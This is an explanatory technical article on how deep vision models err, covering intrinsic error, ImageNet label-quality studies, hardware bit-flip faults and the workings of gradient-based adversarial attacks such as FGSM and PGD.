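# Sources of Error in Deep Vision Models: Model Inaccuracy, Adversarial Attacks and Hardware Noise

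## Three ways a vision model can be wrong, and how each is measured

A deep vision model is a neural network that takes a digital image and computes what the image shows. Cars use such models to find pedestrians and read signs, and hospitals use them to sort scans. All of them make mistakes. Some mistakes occur because the model learned its task imperfectly from a finite set of examples. Others occur because someone altered the image to mislead the model, or because the chip computed something other than what the model specifies. Researchers in machine learning, computer security and hardware reliability have mostly studied these problems separately, and each field measures error differently. An error rate of 1% can mean that the model mislabels one image in a hundred, that a successful attack exists for one image in a hundred, or that one hardware fault in a hundred changes the answer.

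### Classifiers, detectors and test sets

An image classifier assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. A colour photograph enters the network as three brightness values per pixel, which pass through a series of layers. Most layers multiply their inputs by stored constants, called weights, and add up the products. Each layer's results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. Between the multiplications are simple non-linear steps, the most common of which, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels, after which the weights stay fixed. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

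An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position in the image, a class and a score. It can therefore miss an object, report one that is not there, or put the right label in the wrong place. Counting these errors requires choosing how much two boxes must overlap to count as the same, so a detector's error rate cannot be compared directly with a classifier's. The definitions below are for classifiers.

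Four datasets recur in the experiments:

- ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household objects, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, according to ImageNet, the project that publishes it.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny images (32 by 32 pixels) in 10 classes.
- CIFAR-100 has as many images of the same size, in 100 classes.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has more than 50,000 photographs of road signs in 43 classes.

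### Definitions

Let f be the model, x an image and y its correct label. Let x′ be an altered version of x, and let g be the model as the hardware executes it.

The intrinsic error rate is P(f(x) ≠ y), the probability that the model mislabels an unaltered image when the hardware works. Clean accuracy is one minus this rate. *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network* (Rahman, Laskar and Li, 2024) reports clean accuracies of 71.3% to 85.7% for popular ImageNet models, so intrinsic error rates of about 14% to 29% are typical. In practice, y is the label the annotators chose, which is sometimes wrong in ImageNet.

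The adversarial error rate is the share of images for which at least one x′ within the perturbation budget has f(x′) ≠ y. The budget is the largest change that the attack may make, for example 4/255 of the brightness range at each pixel value. Robust accuracy is one minus this rate. An x′ identical to x also lies within the budget, so an image that the model already mislabels counts as an adversarial error before anyone has attacked it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as an equation:

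adversarial error = intrinsic error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the model labels correctly but that a permitted change can move across the boundary between two classes.

Lowering one of the two terms can raise the other, as Zhang and colleagues show with a small example. They divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε, labelled alternately negative and positive. A classifier that knows the strips exactly has an intrinsic error of zero, but if an attacker may shift each number by ε, every number can reach a neighbouring strip and the adversarial error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% on both measures, so its robust accuracy is better than that of the exact classifier. The example also shows that the definition assumes the label y stays fixed when the input x changes. This is reasonable for a photograph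 and a budget of 4/255, since nobody would see the difference, but in the example a number that crosses into a neighbouring strip belongs to the other class.

The hardware-induced error rate, P(g(x) ≠ f(x)), measures how often the hardware's answer g(x) differs from the model's answer f(x), whether or not f(x) matches the true label y. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) uses this criterion under the name SDC-1, where SDC stands for silent data corruption. An SDC-1 error occurs when the top-ranked class differs from that of a fault-free run. The paper also uses looser and stricter criteria, such as a new top class from outside the original top five, or a shift of more than 10% in the top score. The choice of criterion hardly mattered for the ImageNet networks, but it mattered a good deal for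 a small CIFAR-10 network, because with only ten classes the new top class is usually one of the original top five.

### Why the rates bound the total but do not add up to it

Leave attackers out for a moment. If the executed model gives a wrong answer, g(x) ≠ y, then either the model itself was wrong or the hardware changed its answer. There is no other possibility, because if f(x) = y and g(x) = f(x), then g(x) = y. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

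P(g(x) ≠ y) ≤ P(f(x) ≠ y) + P(g(x) ≠ f(x)).

The sum is only an upper limit on the total error. Suppose a model mislabels 200 of 1,000 images, and hardware faults then change its answer on 10 images. The limit is 210 errors. But if 7 of those changes spoil a correct answer, 2 replace one wrong label with another, and 1 corrects a wrong label, the total is 200 + 7 − 1 = 206. The two images that went from wrong to wrong failed in both ways but count only once. In general, the total equals the intrinsic error, plus the correct answers that faults spoil, minus the wrong answers that faults correct.

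With an attacker the same reasoning gives

P(g(x′) ≠ y) ≤ adversarial error + P(g(x′) ≠ f(x′)).

Adding the intrinsic error as well would still give a valid upper limit, but one higher than necessary, because the adversarial error already includes it. For example, a model with 20% intrinsic error and 60% adversarial error fails on at most 60% of images while its hardware works, not 80%.

The hardware term in this second inequality also refers to altered images. A successful attack may move an image only just across the boundary between two classes, where a small numerical disturbance could change the label again. A fault rate measured on clean photographs therefore may not hold for attacked ones.

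### A frequency, a worst case and a conditional probability

Intrinsic error is the fraction of images a model gets wrong. With 50,000 validation images, a measured accuracy of 80% varies by chance by only about a third of a percentage point either way, so the estimate is precise for images like those in the validation set. It applies to a car's camera to the extent that the camera's images resemble the validation images.

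Adversarial error counts an image as a failure if any altered version within the budget gets a wrong label. A budget of 4/255 lets each brightness value move up or down by as many as four steps out of 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, so the budget allows roughly 9 to the power of 150,528 versions. How often a mislabeled version would reach a real camera depends on how often somebody makes one, which testing on a dataset cannot measure. Researchers look for x′ with search algorithms, which can miss an alteration that exists, so the adversarial error they report is a lower limit on the true one.

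Hardware-induced error is normally measured as the probability that the predicted label changes, given that a fault has occurred. Faults are too rare to wait for, so experimenters inject them by flipping a bit during a run, in simulation or on a real chip, and check whether the label changes. Rahman and colleagues, like most of the field, inject exactly one fault per run. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, gathered such figures from several studies and found values from about 0.09% of injected faults, for a driving network, to 1.6%, for an ImageNet classifier. The studies injected faults at different places and into different number formats, so these figures can't be used to rank the networks. But in all of the studies most faults were masked, meaning the final prediction stayed the same.

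To get from there to an error rate in use, one has to multiply by how often faults happen. Hardware engineers state that rate in FIT, failures in time, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. The 2017 study by Li and colleagues computes the rate for a chip as a sum over its components:

FIT = Σ (raw fault rate per megabit × size of the component × probability that a fault there changes the output)

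They take a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit for soft errors, temporary faults that corrupt a value without damaging the chip. One memory buffer in the accelerator design they studied holds 784 kilobytes, or about 6.1 megabits, which gives roughly 125 bit flips per billion hours. If one flip in a hundred changed the predicted label, the buffer would contribute 1.25 FIT. The last factor in the formula varies widely. With the same raw fault rate, their results for the arithmetic circuits alone range from 0.002 to 2.45 FIT, depending on the network and the number format.

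The effect of a hardware fault depends on where it occurs, too. A corrupted value in an arithmetic circuit enters one calculation, whereas a corrupted weight in a buffer may enter many. Particles also have more time to hit a value that is stored longer. An experiment that injects faults evenly across all the numbers in a program therefore does not reproduce the mix of faults that occurs in hardware.

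Road-vehicle safety rules require the whole chip that runs a self-driving car's network to have a soft-error rate below 10 FIT, or 10 failures per billion hours. At that limit, a chip would fail on average once in 100 million hours, about 11,400 years of continuous operation. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have three or four failures a year.

Intrinsic errors are far more frequent. A classifier that labels 30 images a second and gets 1% of them wrong makes 1,080 errors an hour, about a hundred billion times the 10 FIT limit. The comparison is crude, since successive video frames are nearly alike and a car does not act on every frame, but it shows why some researchers, as Rahman and colleagues report, have wondered whether networks need protection from hardware faults at all. Rahman and colleagues answer that it depends on the kind of mistake. A model that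 errs on its own tends to confuse similar things, such as a cat and a dog, while a fault can make it label a truck as a bird. They separately count safety-critical misclassifications, which are confusions between classes that would call for different actions, whereas a plain error rate gives both kinds of mistake the same weight.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

A fault can have such a drastic effect because of the way computers store numbers. The usual format for weights and activations has been the 32-bit floating-point number, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, 8 bits hold the exponent and 23 bits hold the fraction. The value is

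(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127),

where the exponent field runs from 1 to 254. The two remaining exponent codes are reserved: 0 for zero and extremely small numbers, and 255 for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation.

The number 0.5 is 1 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 126 (01111110 in binary) and its fraction field is all zeros. Flipping one bit changes the number as follows.

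| Bit that flips | Exponent field afterwards | New value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top exponent bit | 11111110 (254) | 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 01111111 (127) | 1.0 |
| Sign bit | 01111110 (126) | −0.5 |
| Last fraction bit | 01111110 (126) | about 0.50000006 |

Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, while flipping the last fraction bit adds about 0.00000006. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives the general rule that a flip in exponent bit j, counting from zero, multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 2^j, while the effect of a flip in the fraction stays bounded.

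The direction of the flip also matters. Any number smaller than 2 in size has a 0 as its top exponent bit, so a flip there can only be from 0 to 1. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁶, exactly 1 becomes infinity, and anything between 1 and 2 becomes NaN. Zero, a very common activation after ReLU, becomes 2. Numbers of 2 and above have a 1 in that position, and the flip shrinks them to almost zero, which usually does less harm. Trained networks consist mostly of small numbers, so most flips of this bit go from 0 to 1. The experiments in *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), on small classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, are consistent with this. The top exponent bit was the worst place for a flip, flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0, and flips outside the exponent mostly did no significant damage. Sign flips caused no severe damage in those experiments.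 *V-ABFT* (2026) rates them as a moderate danger, but for training, where a wrong sign pushes the weights in the wrong direction.

Even an enormous wrong value can disappear as it passes through the network. If it is negative, the next ReLU sets it to zero. Pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations, discard a wrong value that is too small but pass on one that is too large. Li and colleagues found in 2017 that ReLU and pooling together masked 84% of injected faults before the last layer of one network that used 16-bit floating-point numbers. A NaN is harder to remove because nearly every calculation involving one produces another. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024), which studies networks that assign a class to every pixel, describes a NaN spreading until the whole output was wrong.

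A bit flip can do less damage in a number format with a smaller range. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats, in which the binary point stays in one place. One holds values up to about two million and the other up to 32. Flipping the same high-order bit changed the label in 26.65% of runs with the wide format and in 0.22% with the narrow one.

### Soft errors, permanent faults, analog noise and rounding

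A soft error occurs when a particle, from cosmic rays or from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging, frees enough electric charge in the silicon to flip a stored bit. According to *V-ABFT*, the charge needed has fallen as transistors have shrunk. Writing a new value into the same cell removes the error, and the next particle will almost certainly strike somewhere else, so one random flip per run is a fair model of soft errors.

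A single random bit flip is a poor model of a permanent fault, in which a manufacturing defect or wear has damaged the circuit itself. A defective multiplier can give the same wrong product whenever the same inputs arrive, thousands of times in a single image. If the hardware doesn't detect the error, the result is silent data corruption. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (Meta, 2025) puts silent data corruption in Meta's data centres at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical figure of one per million for bit flips from soft errors, and attributes it largely to silicon defects. Some of these defects depend on voltage, temperature and the data being processed, and some appear only after months of use. *Robust AI*, a current textbook chapter from MLSysBook, describes temporary faults as a thousand times more common than permanent ones, citing a source from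 2005. The two figures count different things, since one bad chip may produce errors for months. Meta's figure is more relevant to large fleets of recent accelerators, and it suggests that experiments with single random flips leave out much of what goes wrong.

Analog noise occurs in a different type of hardware. Some accelerators save energy by representing weights as electrical conductances and adding up products as currents. Every result then deviates slightly from the specified value, by a different amount on each run. This happens without any fault, so P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) applies to every run and is not multiplied by the probability of a fault.

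Ordinary digital chips can also disagree because of rounding. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this with arithmetic that keeps only one significant digit. Adding 7 and 4 gives 11, which rounds to 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. Computing 4 − 5 = −1 first and then adding 7 gives 6. Processors split long sums in different ways to save time, so the same model and image can yield slightly different scores. In the paper's experiments, a single input produced up to 26 different outputs across 75 hardware platforms. This makes f slightly ambiguous, because a model file does not normally specify the order of every addition, and an experiment has to choose one correct run as its reference.

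Small numerical differences between platforms rarely change the predicted label. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small CIFAR-10 classifier on one chip with two different software back ends. The outputs differed on all 1,000 test images, agreeing on average in only the first 15 of the 23 fraction bits, but no predicted label changed. When they converted the model to 8-bit integers, the outputs became identical. A label can flip only when two classes are almost tied. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors labelled an image "shirt" with a score of 0.50000011, and an AMD processor labelled it "coat" with 0.49999996.

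## ImageNet relabelled: how much of the measured error is the model's

The intrinsic error rate, P(f(x) ≠ y), depends on the label y as much as on the model. ImageNet's labels date from 2012. The dataset's builders searched for photographs of each class, and crowd workers then confirmed or rejected that class without listing what else the photograph showed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch and published the result as ReImageNet. By their count, about 12% of the original labels are wrong.

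A wrong label can lower a model's score by making a correct answer count as an error, or raise it by making a wrong answer count as correct when it matches the label.

### How the annotators worked

Seven people labelled the images. None was a professional in the fields relevant to ImageNet's finer distinctions, though the team included dog and car enthusiasts. They first studied classes that earlier work had found to overlap, such as "laptop" and "notebook", or "keyboard" and "space bar". Then they practised on classes chosen for their difficulty until their labels met a quality threshold. During the project, the researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same images without telling them, and compared their labels.

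Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the team split them into 97 groups of related classes, with a median of seven per group. Before labelling a class, an annotator looked through its photographs and wrote a definition to fit them, because the class names are often misleading. The "tiger cat" class, for instance, contains striped tabbies, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. The annotator then drew a box around each object that belonged to any ImageNet class. At first annotators had to label everything visible, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so the team limited them to objects that stand out on first viewing.

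Models made suggestions to the annotators throughout the relabelling. An object detector proposed up to five boxes per image, and OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, listed its 20 most likely classes beside sample photographs. Annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions. In a second pass, unfinished when the paper appeared, the suggestions came from multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions may nudge annotators towards certain labels.

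In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 625 ImageNet classes and found evidence that human annotators needed a model's help. The annotators reviewed the images for which they had rejected the original label and their new label differed from the answer given by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They saw the competing answers without being told the source of each. In about half of the cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. Where they had given an image a single new label, they discarded it 50.6% of the time. These were the most disputed images in the set, so little can be inferred from this figure about the typical label, but "corrected" labels can also be wrong.

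### What changed in the scores

In ReImageNet, 16,666 images (33.3%) have more than one valid label and 1,886 (3.8%) have none, because they show nothing from the 1,000 classes. The 12% of labels that are wrong belong to those 1,886 images, another 2,763 whose only valid label differs from the original, and 1,387 with several valid labels that do not include the original. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. The team identified a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" as a sidewinder, a lookalike from another continent, by tracing the picture to a biologist in Utah.

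The table gives the share of correct answers among the 48,114 images that have at least one valid label. The last column covers only the 2,763 images with a single valid label that differs from the original.

| Model | Original labels | ReImageNet | Where the only valid label is new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | 46.11% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.74% | 88.99% | 42.60% |
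| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 87.69% | 35.87% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | 35.58% |

The models differ in how much they depend on ImageNet's own labels. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose multimodal model from OpenAI, describes the image in free text, and a separate program picks the class name closest in meaning. SigLIP 2 compares the image directly with the class names. DINOv3 learned to represent images without labels, but in this test its answer comes from the labels of the 11 most similar images in ImageNet's training set. EVA-02 is a supervised classifier whose training included ImageNet's labels, and it had the highest ImageNet score on a widely used public leaderboard. The more a model depends on those labels, the less it gains from the correction. EVA-02 is still the best of the four overall but the worst on the images in the last column.

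### Why the best supervised models barely gain

EVA-02's score hardly changes under the new labels because its gains and losses nearly cancel. On the 31,250 images in Kisel and colleagues' 625 classes, EVA-02 is right on 90.13% by the original labels, 90.04% by the new ones and 84.37% by both. It is therefore right by the original label alone on 5.76% of the images, or about 1,800. This can happen only where the annotators rejected the original label in favour of another, which they did on 2,972 images. EVA-02 gave the rejected label on about 61% of those.

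The same calculation gives 38% for GPT-4o, 48% for the largest SigLIP 2 and 55% for EfficientNetV2, another supervised classifier. The fairest comparison is between SigLIP 2 and EfficientNetV2, which score nearly the same on the original labels (84.1% and 85.3%). Of the two, the supervised EfficientNetV2 repeats rejected labels more often.

One explanation is that supervised models have learned to reproduce ImageNet's labelling mistakes. The training labels came from the same process as the validation labels and presumably contain similar mistakes. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had already raised this possibility in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They collected new validation labels, known as ReaL, and found that recent progress looked substantially smaller on these than on the original labels.

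The annotators may also have been wrong, and EVA-02 right, on some of the 2,972 images. The new labels may also favour models like SigLIP, because the suggestions came from its relative OpenCLIP and none came from EVA-02. A small test on four classes from the weasel family is less affected by these problems because a wildlife expert supplied the labels. More than half of the photographs in the "weasel" class had a wrong label, and many of these showed other members of the family. Across the four classes, the expert rejected the original label on 47 of 159 images. SigLIP 2 named the right animal on 89% of those 47, GPT-4o on 74% and EVA-02 on 57%. Habits learned in training therefore probably explain part of EVA-02's missing gain. But EVA-02 was still right on more than half of these images, even though its training would have favoured a mistake, and 47 images are too few to estimate the size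 of the effect across ImageNet.

### Several right answers, and several ways to ask

Scores on the two sets of labels are not directly comparable, because ReImageNet counts any of an image's valid labels as correct. One photograph originally labelled "computer mouse" has eight, including the desk, the keyboard and a T-shirt. GPT-5.4 gains roughly 2,450 correct answers under the new labels. It has only about 1,830 correct answers on images whose original label the annotators rejected, so at least 620 of the gains come from images whose original label was valid but where GPT-5.4 named something else in the picture. Those gains are fair, but they result from the change in scoring rules rather than from the correction of wrong labels.

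Images with more valid labels are not necessarily easier, because they tend to be cluttered scenes. EVA-02 is right on 90.7% of images with two labels and 92.3% of those with six or more. To restore a single right answer, Volkov and colleagues also cut out 38,628 image regions that each contain exactly one labelled object. EVA-02's accuracy on these is 77.8%, and SigLIP 2's is 78.9%. However, the crops also remove the surroundings, and EVA-02 was trained on whole images, so its drop from 91% reflects both the stricter test and the unfamiliar input.

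For multimodal models, the measured error also depends on the prompt and the program that reads the answers, and these matter even more than the labels. Measured against the original labels, GPT-4o scores 70.9% when it describes the image freely and 76.4% when it receives the list of 1,000 classes and a program maps any answer outside the list to the nearest class. In a multiple-choice test, it scores 99.6% with three random wrong options but 90.7% when the wrong options are classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one. The order of the images also has an effect. When Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten images at a time, its score rose from 75.8% to 86.0% if all ten came from the same class, because it tended to give the whole batch one label.

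### An expert review of 676 mistakes

Accuracy scores alone do not show what kind of mistakes remain. In 2022, when the best classifiers had just passed 90% on the original labels, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues at Google reviewed every apparent mistake of ViT-3B, a classifier with three billion parameters, in *When does dough become a bagel?* They used a part of the validation set for which experts had previously recorded several valid labels per image. By those labels, the model was right 96.3% of the time and made 676 mistakes.

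A panel of five reviewed all 676 mistakes. In one case, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found the same car model with the same style of licence plate. Overall, it removed 298 of the mistakes because the answer was correct or unclear, or because the original label was wrong. This raised the model's accuracy to 97.9% and left 378 mistakes, which the panel sorted into four categories.

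| Category | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confusion between similar classes | 64.0% | A wall clock, labelled "sundial" by the model |
| Confusion with something that has no ImageNet class | 14.3% | A chinchilla, labelled "hamster" (the official label was "syringe") |
| Misleading surroundings or an unrelated answer | 13.8% | A desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer, labelled "desktop computer" |
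| Untypical example of its class | 7.9% | An unusual stove, labelled "hamper" |

The panel also rated 40.7% of the 378 mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knows the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong. Calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle was a major mistake, while confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, two breeds of large white dog, was a minor one. The rating does not measure how dangerous a mistake would be.

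Even models that outscored people made obvious mistakes. On 1,000 images that human labellers had also classified, ViT-3B was right on 97.8% and the best human on 97.4%. The human was better on objects (99.0% against 98.1%) but worse on animals and other organisms. Vasudevan and colleagues then collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made major mistakes, and published them as a test set called ImageNet-Major. The best model not used to select the images got 42 right. Vasudevan's team found no statistical evidence that stronger models eliminate major mistakes first. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) had more data. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, they used a program instead of a panel to sort the errors of over 900 models, and found that the proportion of severe errors falls markedly as accuracy on the original labels rises.

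The 2022 review could only improve the model's score, because the panel examined only answers that disagreed with the labels. It missed images where the model agreed with a wrong label. In ReImageNet, where annotators checked every image, EVA-02 lost as much from such cases as it gained from label corrections in its favour. The often repeated finding that nearly half of a top model's mistakes are not mistakes is therefore correct for the answers the panel reviewed, but it does not mean that the true error rate is half the measured one.

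### Harder benchmarks collect wrong labels

As scores on ImageNet approached their ceiling, researchers built harder test sets from the images that existing models got wrong. This selects for wrongly labelled images as well as difficult ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), a study from Meta, used ReImageNet to measure the effect. It found 1,892 validation images that each of 66 supervised classifiers got wrong. Of those with a definite annotation, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% across the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. The 11.1% rate is a little below 12% because Guo left out images that the annotators had marked as unsure.

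Guo then checked two published benchmarks. ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images, about half from ImageNet's validation set. It includes only images that CLIP, an image–text model, misclassified in all of 324 different crops. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, misclassified. Where no human relabelling existed, Guo used two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges and counted an image as mislabelled if both classified it that way. The table shows the share of the five most accurate models' errors that were on mislabelled images.

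| Images | Source of the verdict | Share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-Hard, random sample of 598 | AI judges | 31–37% |
| ImageNet-Hard, all images | ReImageNet for the ImageNet half, AI judges for the rest | 42–48% |
| ImageNet-Hard, ImageNet half only | ReImageNet | 47–51% |
| ImageNet-A, random sample of 600 | AI judges | 5–10% |

The range for the 598-image sample is probably too low. The judges called 17% of its ImageNet images mislabelled, whereas the rate according to ReImageNet is 32%. The ImageNet-A figure is even less reliable. A human annotator who labelled some of those images without seeing the judges' verdicts found 14 wrong labels, and the judges had caught only one of them.

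A model that disagrees with a wrong label may still be wrong about the image. When Guo rescored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard and accepted only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the image, the best model's accuracy rose by one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. About a quarter of its errors became correct answers, but 13% of its correct answers became errors because they had matched a label for something that was not in the image. A more lenient method, which adds the new labels but keeps the old ones, raises the same model's accuracy by eight points. Most of the difference between the two gains comes from still giving credit for answers that match wrong labels.

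### Do datasets derived from ImageNet have more errors?

Many other test sets use ImageNet's classes with new images. Volkov and colleagues estimate that label errors are 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in six of these sets as in ImageNet. They made this estimate without relabelling the images, by keeping only those on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, two models that tend to make different mistakes, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, ReImageNet's labels differ from this shared answer in 2% to 5% of cases, depending on which classes are included. The six sets' own labels differ from it more often. In the comparison with ImageNet-A, the rates are 2.57% for ImageNet and 14.80% for ImageNet-A, a factor of 5.8. In the comparison with ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 images collected to resemble the original validation set, they are 4.74% and 11.15%, a factor of 2.4.

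The ImageNet rate in this comparison is computed from the corrected labels, so it measures how often the two models are wrong together and excludes ImageNet's own label errors. The ratio is therefore not evidence that a derived dataset has more label errors than ImageNet. The difference between the two rates is more useful, because if the models are equally reliable on both sets of images, the excess contradictions must come from faulty labels in the derived dataset. Under that assumption, at least 433 labels are wrong in ImageNet-A (about 6% of its images) and at least 436 in ImageNet-V2 (about 4%), both lower shares than the 12% in ImageNet.

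Even the lower limits assume that two agreeing models are as reliable on the new images as on the old ones. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, because its photographs were chosen for having fooled a classifier, and images that fool one model may well fool two others in the same way. Guo's judges found about two thirds of the wrong labels on difficult ImageNet images but almost none on ImageNet-A, so their reliability on one set did not carry over to the other.

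Anzaku et al. (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much of models' lower accuracy on ImageNet-V2 to its higher share of images with several valid labels. If both models name a second object that is in the image, their answer counts as an error on ImageNet-V2, even though its single label is also correct. ReImageNet would have counted the answer as correct.

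Human labels give a more direct answer. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a relabelling of ImageNet-V2 in which two people checked each image, with suggestions from EVA-02, and more experienced annotators settled the disagreements. Of the 10,000 images, 6,425 met the criteria for disagreement. By Guo's count from the final labels, 11.9% of ImageNet-V2's original labels are wrong. For ImageNet, the figure is 11.1% by ReImageNet and 15.7% by ReaL, whose method was closer to the one used here. For ImageNet-A, the human annotator found 10% of labels wrong among 140 images, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%, compared with 6.5% for the same 200 classes in ImageNet. The annotator marked another 60 images as unclear, so the true rate may be higher. These counts are compatible with the lower limits, but they do not support the idea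 that ImageNet-V2 has more than twice ImageNet's error rate, or ImageNet-A nearly six times.

### What intrinsic error can mean

EVA-02's intrinsic error ranges from 3.7% to 15.3%, depending on who relabelled the images. When Volkov and colleagues scored it against several earlier relabellings, its accuracy was 96.3% on the expert labels that the 2022 review started from, 91.4% on ReaL, and 84.7% on another set from 2020. Some of these sets cover only part of the validation images, but EVA-02 scores between 90.6% and 90.9% on each part by the original labels, so the choice of images explains little of the spread. Changing the labels shifts the figure by more than eleven percentage points, compared with about a third of a point from chance.

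Some of this disagreement would remain however carefully people worked. ReImageNet and ReaL agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. About 6% of the original labels are wrong under both sets of labels, and about 20% under at least one. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images with pixel-identical copies in ImageNet's training set that have different labels. In many of these cases both labels are defensible. For such an image, P(f(x) ≠ y) has no single value until someone decides which labels to accept, and it has no sensible value for the 3.8% of images with no valid class.

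An intrinsic error rate on ImageNet therefore measures how often a model disagrees with a particular set of labels, and reports should name that set along with the number. Relabelling changes the differences between models less than it changes the absolute figures. In Guo's strict rescoring of ImageNet-Hard, no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

Some of the errors are real despite the uncertainty. ViT-3B's major mistakes alone make up just under 1% of the images that the panel's labels covered, and this is a lower limit because the panel did not look for mistakes that the labels had hidden. Guo also selected 444 images that most of the 66 classifiers got wrong and whose original label is the only valid one according to both relabellings. Another 36 models, which were not used in the selection, classified an average of 44% of these images correctly.

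Label errors don't affect the hardware-induced error rate, since its definition does not involve y, but they do affect robust accuracy. If a model's prediction matches an incorrect label and an attack then changes that prediction to the correct class, the standard metric counts the attack as successful.

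## Robust accuracy on ImageNet under standard attacks

An ordinary ImageNet classifier has almost no robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one undefended ResNet-50 for comparison. It labels 76.52% of unaltered test images correctly, but none when an attacker can change each brightness value by up to 4/255. The best defended models on the leaderboard still label almost 60% correctly under the same limit. These figures depend on how well the attack searches for changes that cause errors.

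### How a gradient attack works

Most attacks reuse the machinery of training. The model turns its class scores into probabilities that add up to one, and a number called the loss expresses how far these are from the right answer. The usual loss is the cross-entropy,

L = −log p_y,

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the correct class 90%, and 4.6 if it gives it 1%.

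Training computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker with a copy of the model keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image, and adjusts the pixel values to raise the loss.

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. It moves every brightness value by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The size of the gradient doesn't matter, because the budget limits each value separately, and moving one value less would not allow another to move more. Each value contributes very little, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. If moving one value by 1/255 adds only 0.00001 to the loss, moving all of them by 4/255 adds about 6, which is enough to lower the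 probability of the correct class from nearly 100% to about 0.2%.

That sum assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way, and in a deep network it doesn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

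x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^t, y)) ).

Here x^t is the image after t steps, θ stands for the weights, α is the step size and ∇ₓ L is the gradient with respect to the image. The projection Π moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one. (The attack "descends" only in the sense that it lowers the negative of the loss.)

The table shows one step for three brightness values, with a step size of 2 and a budget of 4, both in units of 1/255. Earlier steps have changed the first two values.

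| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | 120 | 64 | 254 |
| Permitted range | 116 to 124 | 60 to 68 | 250 to 255 |
| Current image | 123 | 63 | 254 |
| Gradient | +0.0008 | −0.00002 | +0.0003 |
| After the signed step | 125 | 61 | 256 |
| After projection | 124 | 61 | 255 |

Value 1 would have ended 5 units from the original, so the projection returns it to 124. Value 3 stops at 255 because no pixel can be brighter. Value 2 moves as far as the others, although its gradient is 40 times smaller than value 1's.

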